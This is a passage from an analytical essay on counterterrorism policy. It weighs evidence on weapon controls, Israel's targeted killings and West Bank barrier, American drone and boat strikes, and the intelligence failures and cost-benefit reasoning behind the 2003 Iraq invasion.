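Restricting access to weapons and their ingredients does little against knives and vehicles, which are everywhere, but is more promising for explosives. The European Union restricts public sales of some explosive ingredients and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Someone working alone has no contact with accomplices for the authorities to detect, but still has to buy ingredients from somebody, and a seller's report can alert them to that purchase. The protection is far from complete, and Europol still lists homemade explosives from publicly available ingredients, and the misuse of powerful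 fireworks, among the continuing threats.

Guns are easier to control than knives but much more common than explosives. Two-thirds of the American attackers the FBI studied used guns. In the European Union, where guns are generally harder to buy, only one of the 12 completed lone attacks in 2025 involved a firearm. Gun laws probably save lives by leaving some attackers with less deadly weapons. They would not have prevented Jabbar's truck attack, which caused half of the 28 terrorism deaths in the United States that year.

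The Bondi attackers, a father and son, got their guns despite Australia's strict laws. The father had a licence and legally owned six. The domestic intelligence agency had examined the son in 2019 and found no sign of a continuing threat. A licensing check that covered the whole household might have linked the father's licence to the inquiry into his son, though an old inquiry that found no threat would be weak grounds for refusing a relative's licence. During the attack, a passer-by wrestled a gun away from one of the men, and police then shot both attackers. New South Wales has since limited most licence holders to four guns. An attacker needs only one, so the limit will probably matter less than the decision about who gets a licence.

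## Targeted killing and physical barriers: Israel and the American drone campaign

A Palestinian suicide bomber often reached his target alone, but a group such as Hamas had usually recruited him, built his bomb and found him a way into Israel. From 2000 Israel tried to stop these attacks by arresting or killing the organisers and by building a barrier to keep the bombers out. The United States later made heavy use of targeted killing, which is a state's planned killing of a particular person who is not in its custody.

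### The Second Intifada

The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israel, began in late September 2000, after peace talks failed. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009) provides the attack and killing figures below, based mainly on records from the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. A fatal attack is one that killed at least one Israeli.

| Year | Suicide attacks (fatal) | Israelis killed in them | Targeted killings | Other events |
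|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, from 29 September | 2 (0) | 0 | 9 | Uprising begins |
| 2001 | 25 (11) | 79 | 24 | Ariel Sharon becomes prime minister |
| 2002 | 58 (32) | 215 | 19 | Army retakes West Bank cities, barrier construction begins |
| 2003 | 22 (16) | 137 | 24 | First barrier sections open, summer ceasefire |
| 2004, to mid-January 2005 | 16 (8) | 54 | 6 by the end of April | Mass arrests, Yasser Arafat dies |

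The worst month was March 2002, when a bomber killed 30 people at a Passover meal in Netanya. Israel responded with Operation Defensive Shield, in which the army occupied Palestinian cities, arrested suspects and destroyed bomb workshops. Palestinian groups declared a ceasefire in June 2003, but it collapsed in August. Mahmoud Abbas, who opposed the armed uprising, became Palestinian president in January 2005 and agreed a truce with Sharon the next month. Suicide bombers killed 23 Israelis in 2005, 13 in 2006 and three in 2007.

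Too many things changed at once to attribute the fall in suicide attacks to any one of them. The measures also made each other more effective. Soldiers in Palestinian cities could arrest suspects, who could reveal where others were hiding. Israel's security service argued that the barrier gave it more chances to catch bombers on the way. According to the Washington Institute, an American research group, 35 suicide attacks came from Nablus and Jenin before Israel finished the northern section of the barrier. In the first half of 2004 the army stopped every bomber from those cities, but it was also operating inside them.

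Israel's targeted killings and barriers overlapped with other policies, including the punitive demolition of attackers' homes. The study *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* found that these demolitions led to fewer suicide attacks in the following month.

The groups may not have been trying any less. In *Do Targeted Assassinations Work*, Hafez and Hatfield reproduce army figures showing 135 successful and 431 unsuccessful attacks between October 2000 and November 2004. They note that the combined number had not fallen by June 2004, though Israel was foiling most of the attacks. The security service said that in 2004 it arrested 365 people before they could launch suicide attacks, 46 of them at the last moment.

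These figures probably exaggerate how persistent the attackers were. Israel's intelligence improved once its troops were back in the cities, and better intelligence leads to the discovery of more plots. Jaeger and Paserman also found that an army list of ten prominent "prevented attacks" included arrests of drivers and planners, and at least one planned attack that was not a suicide bombing.

### Did targeted killings reduce attacks?

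Giora Eiland, an Israeli general, gave four conditions for a targeted killing. Arrest had to be almost impossible, the target had to be important, the killing had to put few civilians at risk, and the target had to be planning or carrying out an attack. Army commanders and lawyers reviewed the intelligence before ministers decided.

The killing of Salah Shehada shows how hard it was to meet all four. *Do Targeted Killings Work* (Byman, 2006) reports that the Hamas commander had directed up to 52 operations that killed 220 civilians and 16 soldiers. The Palestinian Authority refused Israel's repeated requests to arrest him. In July 2002 an Israeli jet dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the building where he was staying, killing him and 13 civilians, many of them children.

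*What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) compared killings with arrests. Its model tracks a "terror stock", the pool of people available for attacks, which determines the rate of bombings. If the pool contains 100 people, arresting one leaves 99, but killing one leaves 102 if the killing prompts three others to join. In the model fitted to the data, killings of suspects increased estimated recruitment enough to raise the rate of bombings, while deaths of Palestinian civilians had no such effect. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that preventive arrests were more responsible than killings for the fall in attacks. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal, 2006) reported similar results using a different family of models and monthly data from 2001 to 2003.

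The model estimates these recruits from the attacks that followed, not from direct observation. If Israel killed people who were about to strike, some of those attacks may already have been in preparation. That problem affects arrests too, so it does not easily explain why arrests did better. A more serious problem is that Israel was supposed to kill only where it could not make an arrest, so it may have used the two measures against different people in different places.

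Hafez and Hatfield found no sign that Israel's targeted killings raised or lowered Palestinian violence. They counted 151 killings between November 2000 and June 2004 and tested whether violence changed in the same week or up to four weeks later. They included foiled attacks, because a plot that Israel stops is still evidence that a killing failed to deter. A few of their many tests linked killings to later violence or to the success rate of attacks, but the links explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. These results are only weak evidence that killings have no effect, because weekly attack counts vary so much that a modest effect could go undetected.

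Zussman and Zussman (2006), in *Assassinations*, used the Israeli stock market to test indirectly whether targeted killings reduce terrorism. Share prices should rise if investors think a killing will reduce terrorism and fall if they expect it to make things worse. Their working paper, *Targeted Killings*, reports that the market rose after attempts on senior military leaders and fell after attempts on senior political ones. This suggests that the choice of target matters, but share prices only measure investors' expectations, and investors may also have feared the diplomatic consequences of killing a politician.

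Jaeger and Paserman separated deaths from attempted attacks. In the week after Israel killed its target, about 1.1 fewer Israelis died than expected. The effect disappeared over longer periods. Violence originating in the district where the killing took place fell most, which suggests that the killing disrupted the local group and did not merely put Israeli forces on alert everywhere.

Attempted suicide attacks followed a different pattern. In the monthly data, the predicted change after *k* successful killings is

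change in attempts the next month = 1.341*k* − 0.226*k*²

The model predicts 1.1 more attempts for one killing and 2.0 more for three. It predicts fewer attempts only from six killings upward, yet Israel killed five or more targets in only four of the months studied. The second term, which produces the decline, also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data therefore give little support to the idea that Israel could have deterred attacks by killing more people.

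Some of these results are compatible, since a killing could save lives for a week by disrupting a local cell, then bring in recruits whose attacks Israel mostly stops. But Kaplan and colleagues found more bombings after killings, and Hafez and Hatfield found no meaningful change in violence. The results are hard to reconcile partly because researchers disagree about what to count. B'Tselem's narrower definition gives 82 successful operations up to April 2004, while Zussman and Zussman's gives 134 for the same period, partly because it includes some arrest raids that ended in gunfights. Bystanders and others who were not the target made up 38 per cent of the dead on the first count and 59 per cent on the second.

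Kirchofer proposed in *Targeted Killings and Compellence* that targeted killings could work even when a group is still able to attack. A long campaign threatens to leave the group without leaders, so even committed leaders may hold back to save their cause. This could help explain why Hamas accepted a truce in 2005, but so could the barrier, the arrests and the change of Palestinian president.

### Who was retaliating?

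Bloom, a scholar of suicide terrorism, described assassinations and bombings as an endless loop. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) tested this idea using daily death counts. They found that Israel responded predictably to Palestinian violence, but they found no such pattern in Palestinian responses to Israeli violence. Their later paper found that a fatal suicide attack led to about 6.7 more Palestinian deaths in the following week, while failed attacks had no clear effect. Because failed attacks also show what a group intends, Jaeger and Paserman took this difference as a sign that Israel was acting partly out of revenge.

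Other researchers dispute the Palestinian half of that result. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, counted rockets fired from Gaza as well as deaths, and found that both sides retaliated. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, used only deaths, but allowed each day's deaths to depend on the previous eight days, which standard tests favoured, instead of the 14 that Jaeger and Paserman had used. They found a Palestinian response, though the evidence for it was weaker than for the Israeli one. Restrictions on movement made Palestinian retaliation slower and less deadly, so a count of deaths could easily miss it.

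In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the legality of targeted killing depends on the circumstances of each case. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the state needs well-verified information about them before it attacks, and it must arrest them instead if it can do so without too much risk. If it does attack, it must keep the expected harm to bystanders proportionate and hold an independent investigation afterwards.

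### The West Bank barrier

Most of the barrier is a fence with sensors, flanked by a ditch, barbed wire and patrol roads. About 40 km is concrete wall. By the end of 2009 Israel had about 495 km in operation. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2017) used security service records of 17,706 attacks between 1999 and 2011 to test whether the barrier worked. The averages below are for attacks on the Israeli side in the 13 quarters before construction began.

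| Section, north to south | Construction began | Attacks per quarter | Deaths per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirat Zvi to Salem | Late 2002 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Salem to Elkana | Spring 2002 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Elkana to Ofer | Mid-2004 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Ofer to Minharot, including Jerusalem | Early 2003 | 60.6 | 5.4 |
| Minharot to Mezadot | Early 2005 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| South of Mezadot | Not built | 2.7 | 0.2 |

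Israel began building its barrier between Salem and Elkana, an area that had only 9 per cent of the attacks but 28 per cent of the deaths. Across the whole barrier, attacks and deaths fell sharply once construction started. As the barrier lengthened, the reduction in deaths grew but the reduction in attacks shrank. Perry and colleagues attribute this to attackers turning to more opportunistic methods that need less planning.

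Jerusalem was the main exception. Attacks there rose in the long run, and deaths rose at first and stayed somewhat above their earlier level. The barrier there had gaps, and about 250,000 Palestinians in and around Jerusalem could move freely between the city, Israel and the West Bank. Elsewhere, the fall in attacks was large and lasting.

The early effect is hard to interpret because construction began in the spring of 2002, just as the army was retaking the cities. A drop in bombings that quarter could have come from either. Bombings also fell before the first section opened. Perry and colleagues suggest that construction crews and their guards were obstructing the bombers, but the arrests are at least as plausible an explanation.

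The barrier probably did a good deal to reduce the bombings, mostly by making arrests and patrols more effective. The bombings had almost ended by early 2005, when the barrier was only half built and a determined bomber could have gone round it. For similar reasons, sceptics quoted in JNS's *Is Israel's security barrier a terrorism deterrent or political tool* doubt that it caused the fall. But Israel had built first on the most dangerous routes, and a detour gives the security forces more time. In the early years of the uprising, almost no suicide bombers entered Israel from Gaza, which Israel had fenced by 1994.

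Perry and colleagues found little sign of displacement to unfinished sections of the fence or to Israeli targets in the West Bank, where attacks also fell, but their data exclude Gaza. *The Rise and Fall of Suicide Bombings in the Second Intifada* (2010), from the Israeli research institute INSS, concluded that rockets and mortars seemed to have replaced suicide bombing as a preferred method. A fence cannot stop rockets, but they have generally killed fewer people than the bombers did, so this displacement still left Israelis safer.

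Palestinians bore much of the burden. The United Nations humanitarian office calculated that about 85 per cent of the planned route ran inside the West Bank, and that the finished barrier would cut off more than 9 per cent of the territory's land. Farmers needed permits to reach fields on the other side. B'Tselem's *Arrested Development* (2012) describes the harm to work, schooling, medical care and family life, and warns that a planned loop around the settlement of Ma'ale Adumim could separate the northern West Bank from the south. Hardening was very obtrusive in this case because Israel built much of the barrier on Palestinian land.

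On 30 June 2004 Israel's Supreme Court accepted that the barrier had a security purpose, but ordered changes to about 30 km of its route near Jerusalem. The judges decided that the army's route offered only slightly more security than an alternative, which did not justify the much greater harm to villagers. On 9 July the International Court of Justice advised in a non-binding opinion, by 14 votes to one, that building the barrier in occupied territory was illegal. It said that Israel should dismantle those parts and pay compensation, but did not object to a barrier on Israel's own land.

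The Israeli court replied in 2005 that the international judges had not seen enough evidence about security, and it continued to examine the route section by section. It assessed what each section added, much as Stewart and Mueller do for each layer of aviation security. But it mostly did not address the larger question of protecting settlements in occupied territory.

### 7 October 2023

Martin (2023), writing in January, judged Israel's measures against suicide attacks largely successful, but noted that the groups responsible still existed and supported violence. That October, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

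Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza in 2021, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. It had cameras, radar, remote-controlled guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets as cover, used small drones to disable cameras and guns, and broke through the fence at dozens of points with explosives and bulldozers. Several thousand attackers crossed, and too few soldiers were nearby to stop them.

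The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's detailed plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year earlier and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed the warning. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had wrongly assumed Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

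Israeli commanders thought Hamas was deterred and the fence was strong, so they kept few troops behind it. This belief weakened both the barrier and the intelligence, which were supposed to be separate layers, and the two therefore did not fail independently. More surveillance would not have solved this, because Israel already had Hamas's attack plan.

The attack is weaker evidence against barriers in general than against relying on targeted killing to destroy a group. A fence can delay one bomber until a patrol arrives, but it can't stop thousands of men if no patrol comes. Israel had killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor in 2004, and Hamas's military chief in 2012, yet the group still built a force able to overrun a border.

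Columbia University Press' *The Israeli Secret Services vs. Terrorism* summarises Pedahzur's argument, made years before 7 October, that defensive measures, including better domestic intelligence, reduce terrorism far more than military ones. The defensive measures failed too on 7 October, but mainly because Israel had left the barrier thinly manned and misread the intelligence it had.

### American drone strikes

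In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel said publicly that the United States opposed targeted assassinations. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda leader and five other men in a car in Yemen. The Center for Public Integrity (2007) reported that American forces were by then using many Israeli counterterrorism techniques.

Presidential orders have banned assassination since 1976, but Jaeger and Paserman point out that none of them defines the term. The US government holds that a strike on an enemy in an armed conflict, or in self-defence, is not an assassination. It relies on the authority Congress gave the president in September 2001 to use force against those responsible for the attacks and their allies. Critics reply that a man in a village far from any battlefield is a criminal suspect whom the state should arrest. In the tribal areas of north-west Pakistan, where most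 of the early strikes took place, the United States could seldom arrest anyone.

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) compared militant violence in weeks with and without drone strikes in each district of Pakistan's tribal areas from 2007 to 2011. They found that militants carried out fewer and less deadly attacks, and killed fewer tribal elders, around the time of strikes. Letters found in bin Laden's house in 2011 show that he had urged followers to leave the region to escape drones, which supports the idea that the strikes disrupted al-Qaeda.

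Jordan (2009) studied 298 cases of leaders being removed between 1945 and 2004 and found that groups that lost their leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that did not. Groups that were large, old or religious were especially likely to survive. Al-Qaeda was large and religious, so her results suggested that killing its leaders would not destroy it.

Both findings can be true, because a strike may suppress violence in one district for a few weeks while the organisation survives. But the CIA chose when and where to strike, so the drop in violence that Johnston and Sarbahi found may have had other causes. Mahmood and Jetter tried to avoid this problem by using wind, which affects whether drones can fly but should not otherwise affect terrorism. They found more attacks after strikes. Jordan's comparison may also understate the effect of targeted killing, because governments tend to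 go after the leaders of strong groups that would have lasted anyway. Unlike Jordan, Price (2012) found in a study of 207 groups that those that lost a leader were more likely to end.

The case that drones can disrupt a group is therefore reasonable but contested, and the case that they can end one is weak. Al-Qaeda has outlived both bin Laden and his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, whom the United States killed with a drone in Kabul in 2022.

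### Counting and avoiding civilian deaths

In 2016 the US government said its 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, put the number for the same period at 380 to 801. For Pakistan alone from 2004 to 2018, the Bureau estimated 424 to 969 civilian deaths and New America estimated 245 to 303.

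The government has drone footage and intercepted messages that outsiders lack, but it seldom interviews the local witnesses journalists speak to. The government and journalists may also disagree about who was a militant. Some attacks were "signature strikes", in which operators did not know the targets' names but thought they behaved like fighters. Such strikes face the same problem as searching a population for rare plotters, but a false positive does much more harm.

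On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, the US military was expecting another attack, and its drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They saw men load it with containers of water, which they mistook for explosives. A missile then killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

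The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, because the operators had interpreted each ordinary errand as part of a plot. Everyone watching had started with the same assumption, so hours of observation did not correct it. The review found no breach of the law, and nobody was disciplined.

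### Looser rules and strikes on boats

In 2013 President Obama required "near certainty" that a strike outside a war zone would not kill civilians, and allowed one only if capture was not feasible. President Trump relaxed these rules in 2017. President Biden tightened them again in 2022 and generally required his own approval for each target. In early 2025 Trump returned more of the decisions to commanders, and strikes in Somalia rose sharply.

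The bigger change came on 2 September 2025, when American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the administration called drug traffickers from a Venezuelan gang. A second strike killed two men who had survived the first. By the end of the year the United States had announced about 35 such strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, which had killed at least 115 people. The strikes continued even after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

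Most of these strikes are not targeted killings in the strict sense. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a Pentagon briefing that officials did not think they needed to identify the people on board before striking. The attacks resemble signature strikes, but the suspected offence is smuggling, for which American courts do not impose the death penalty in ordinary cases.

The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated terrorist organisations. Many legal scholars reject this claim because selling drugs is not an armed attack and a terrorist designation does not authorise killing. The UN human rights chief called the strikes unlawful. The administration answers that the drugs kill Americans and that years of seizures have not stopped the trade.

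Trump has said each destroyed boat saves 25,000 American lives. At that rate, destroying 35 boats would have saved 875,000 lives, more than ten times the number of Americans who died of drug overdoses in 2024. Most of those deaths involved fentanyl, which enters mainly over land from Mexico, while boats on these routes mostly carry cocaine.

The Coast Guard has long stopped such boats, searched them and arrested the crews. Senator Rand Paul, citing Coast Guard figures, said about a quarter of the boats it boards carry no drugs. In October 2025 two men survived a strike on a semi-submersible vessel, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of putting them on trial. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

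## The Iraq war: acting on uncertain evidence of catastrophic weapons

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq, mainly to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years earlier. Like the drone operators in Kabul, intelligence agencies had seen a threat because they expected one. More than 100,000 people died in the war that followed.

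### The case for war

The invasion was a preventive war, and the argument for it had four premises:

1. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would have a nuclear weapon within years.
2. Its ruler, Saddam Hussein, might give such weapons to terrorists.
3. The threat of retaliation would not reliably deter him or them.
4. Waiting would make the danger worse.

The Bush administration made its general case for preemption in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the September 2002 National Security Strategy. It argued that deterrence had worked against a cautious Soviet Union but was less likely to work against rulers who gambled with their people's lives, and would fail against terrorists who sought death. Because such enemies could strike without warning, it said, the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and be ready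 to act even when it did not know the time and place of an attack.

International lawyers have long accepted preemption in the narrow sense, and the usual example is Israel's strike in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, pointed out that the administration had widened the term to include preventive war. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* defended the change by arguing that modern threats can appear with little or no warning. That argument is fair for hidden weapons, but it sets no clear limit on when a government may attack. The administration's strategy warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression, but its only tests for preemption were clear reasons, measured force and a just cause.

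Britain claimed authority for the war from United Nations resolutions on Iraq's disarmament, including one of November 2002 that gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, rather than from the doctrine of preemption. On 7 March 2003 the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that international law recognised no right of preemption beyond a response to an imminent attack. Hardman reported in the Spectator that a later inquiry under Sir John Chilcot called the way ministers had settled the legal question "far from satisfactory".

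### Testing the premises

Three investigations allow readers to compare the premises with the evidence. Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group's later work, writes in *Finding the Truth* that the group searched for the weapons from May 2003 to September 2004. The group's key findings begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, written for President Bush, examined the failure of American intelligence. Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) examined Britain's decision to go to war.

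| Premise | Evidence before the invasion | Findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons | American agencies had "high confidence" in biological weapons and "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but nuclear inspectors had found no sign of this | Iraq ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, and gave up its biological programme by 1996 |
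| It might arm terrorists | British intelligence thought practical cooperation with al-Qaeda unlikely | The 9/11 Commission found no working partnership between them |
| Retaliation would not deter it | British intelligence expected Iraq to use terrorism only if an attack threatened the regime | Saddam's main aims were to survive and to end UN sanctions |
| Waiting would be worse | British intelligence thought Iraq would need at least five years after sanctions ended to make the material for a nuclear bomb | Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions, but had no formal plan |

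The premise that Iraq might arm terrorists had the least support. In November 2001 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, saw no credible evidence that Iraq had passed weapons technology to terrorist groups. The committee expected Iraq to turn to terrorism in only one situation, which an invasion would create. The Iraq Inquiry accepted that ministers could reasonably fear terrorists with such weapons, but found no basis in the committee's assessments for treating Iraq as that threat.

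The evidence on deterrence is more mixed. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam authorised biological attacks on Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, apparently for use if his enemies threatened his leadership or used unconventional weapons. He never ordered the attacks, which suggests that he could be deterred. But he had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 after badly underestimating the consequences, and deterrence is unreliable against a ruler who makes such mistakes. Still, pressure short of war had achieved more than most outsiders realised. The Survey Group attributed Iraq's decision not to resume chemical weapons production to its wish to escape sanctions or its fear of an attack.

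### How the estimate went wrong

American agencies summarised their views in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors. But it faulted the agencies for letting that suspicion become a presumption, and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had.

The biological estimate depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", who told German intelligence that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile factories. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him without checking his reliability. The estimate cited multiple sources, but the other three had supplied only one report each. American officials had already identified one of the three as a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report. Another took back his story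 after the invasion.

Suppose there is an even chance that the factories exist, and that a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. Three independent reports raise the probability to 96 per cent (odds of 27 to 1), but one man's report raises it only to 75 per cent, however many times he repeats it. CIA reports often did not show whether a series came from one source or several, so analysts could easily mistake repetition for confirmation.

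Analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile factories used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After UN inspectors had searched for years without finding the factories, a CIA memorandum concluded that they were "well hidden". A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability that weapons exist if the searchers had some chance of finding them. The analysts instead required proof that Iraq had no weapons, which was almost impossible to supply.

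The nuclear estimate rested mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the Energy Department's experts thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's rocket analysts judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of the tubes in the declared rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

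Even the Energy Department accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

Analysts lost track of their uncertainty as they built one judgement on another. They inferred from activity at ammunition depots that Iraq had recently added to its chemical weapons. If analysts are 70 per cent sure that such activity involves chemical weapons, and 70 per cent sure that chemical activity would mean new stocks, the evidence gives them only a 49 per cent chance of new stocks. Some of the apparent increase in activity may also have come from more frequent satellite photography, which the analysts did not know about. Curveball's story then made the chemical analysts more confident too, because a country hiding biological weapons seemed likely to be hiding chemical ones.

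Doubts also failed to reach senior officials clearly, or at all. In the October estimate, the agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. A CIA division chief said that a representative of Curveball's handlers had warned him, months before the war, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell never heard this. In February 2003 he described the mobile factories and an accident that had supposedly killed 12 Iraqis to the UN Security Council, and Curveball was the main source for both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

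The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, was unconvinced. It noted that the same management and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, and that the commission had not questioned the president or vice-president.

Some doubts did reach the White House. In October 2002 Bush received a one-page summary that mentioned the dispute over the tubes, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. A month earlier his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had gone to the outer limits of the evidence and left out warnings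 about how thin that evidence was.

### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Cheney was not talking about Iraq, but Suskind presented this rule as a guide to much of the administration's later policy.

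The rule makes sense as a reason to investigate urgently. It is a poor reason to go to war, because it ignores what the war will cost. Break-even analysis, which Stewart and Mueller used for cockpit doors, can include that cost:

break-even probability = (cost of the war + other harm it causes) ÷ (loss if the threat is real × chance that war averts it)

Suppose a war costs $2 trillion and would be certain to avert a $10 trillion loss if the threat were real. The war breaks even if the threat has a 20 per cent chance of being real. At 1 per cent, the government would spend $2 trillion to avert an expected loss of $100 billion. For a 1 per cent chance to justify the war, the loss would have to be $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

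| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| War surely averts the loss | 20% |
| War has a 50% chance of averting it | 40% |
| 50% chance, and the war causes $1 trillion of other harm | 60% |
| 50% chance, and the war causes $3 trillion of other harm | 100% |
| War surely averts the loss, but inspections costing $0.1 trillion would have a 50% chance of doing so | 38% |

The last row compares war with the next best policy instead of with doing nothing. War then costs an extra $1.9 trillion and, if the threat is real, averts an extra $5 trillion in losses.

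The rule contradicts itself even if, as a supporter could argue, no sum of money measures the loss of a city, because war can also lead to catastrophe. There was surely at least a 1 per cent chance that, if Iraq had the weapons, some would reach terrorists in the chaos of an invasion. Looters did ransack Iraq's main nuclear research site in April 2003. Officials who treated every 1 per cent chance of disaster as certain would therefore have had to both invade and not invade.

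### The best defence of acting early

A government cannot recover from waiting until an enemy has used a nuclear weapon. By waiting, it may also lose the option of acting, because invading a country that already has such a weapon is much more dangerous.

Although the Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles, it did find support for this argument. Saddam intended to revive his weapons programmes, and the sanctions restraining him were failing. Iraq had raised more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels. In 2003 it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. It also had designs or plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, although the UN limit was 150 km.

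The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but found after the Gulf War that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had estimated that Iraq might have up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and Iraq later admitted to making 30,165. Errors this large were a good reason for analysts to be less certain about Iraq, but many became more certain that it was hiding something.

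These are stronger arguments for keeping Iraq under pressure than for invading in March 2003. British intelligence thought Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within one to two years if it obtained nuclear material and other essential parts abroad, but there was no evidence that it had tried to get them. Securing nuclear stocks in other countries would make the material harder to get. British officials were also more worried about nuclear and missile proliferation by Iran, North Korea and Libya than by Iraq. The Independent's *Chilcot report* quotes Chilcot as accepting that military action might have been necessary at some point, but saying that Iraq posed no imminent threat in March 2003. Blair wrote in his memoir that he had little doubt someone would eventually have had to deal with Saddam.

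### Inspections as a way to buy information

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, four years after Saddam stopped cooperating with them. On 7 March 2003 the nuclear inspectors reported no sign that Iraq had resumed its nuclear activities. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that Iraq had taken more steps to cooperate since January, and said the remaining work would take months. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. The invasion began on 20 March.

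Suppose officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the threat is real, and that war would cost $2 trillion and certainly prevent a $10 trillion loss. Their estimate is above the 20 per cent threshold, so they would invade. Now suppose inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of finding the weapons if they exist, and never report weapons that don't. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to about 17 per cent, and war is no longer worth its cost. Even if the inspections cost $50 billion, the expected cost of checking first is about $1.8 trillion, compared with $2 trillion for invading at once.

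If the inspectors had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the weapons, an empty search would leave the probability that Iraq had them at 25 per cent. Officials would invade whatever the inspectors reported, so the inspections would have no value. Inspections are useful only if they are thorough enough to change the decision and officials are willing to change it. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported that the Americans intended to set the requirements for inspections so high that Iraq could not delay their policy. Analysts who saw every empty search as successful concealment could also learn little from the inspections.

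Duelfer later described Iraq's readiness to admit the inspectors as a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004).

Delaying the invasion had real drawbacks. Iraq had accepted inspectors under threat of invasion, and the allies could not keep an invasion force waiting indefinitely. American commanders feared that delay would give Iraq more time to prepare and lead to more deaths. Blix said that Iraq's new steps did not amount to the immediate cooperation the UN had demanded. But waiting a few more months would have done far less harm than the war, and most of the Security Council wanted the inspections to continue. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the diplomatic options had not run out and that the war was not a last resort.

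### Deaths, money and terrorism

The war killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 American personnel and, by 2009, more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria. It put the total at $2.9 trillion with veterans' care through 2050, not counting the costs to Iraqis.

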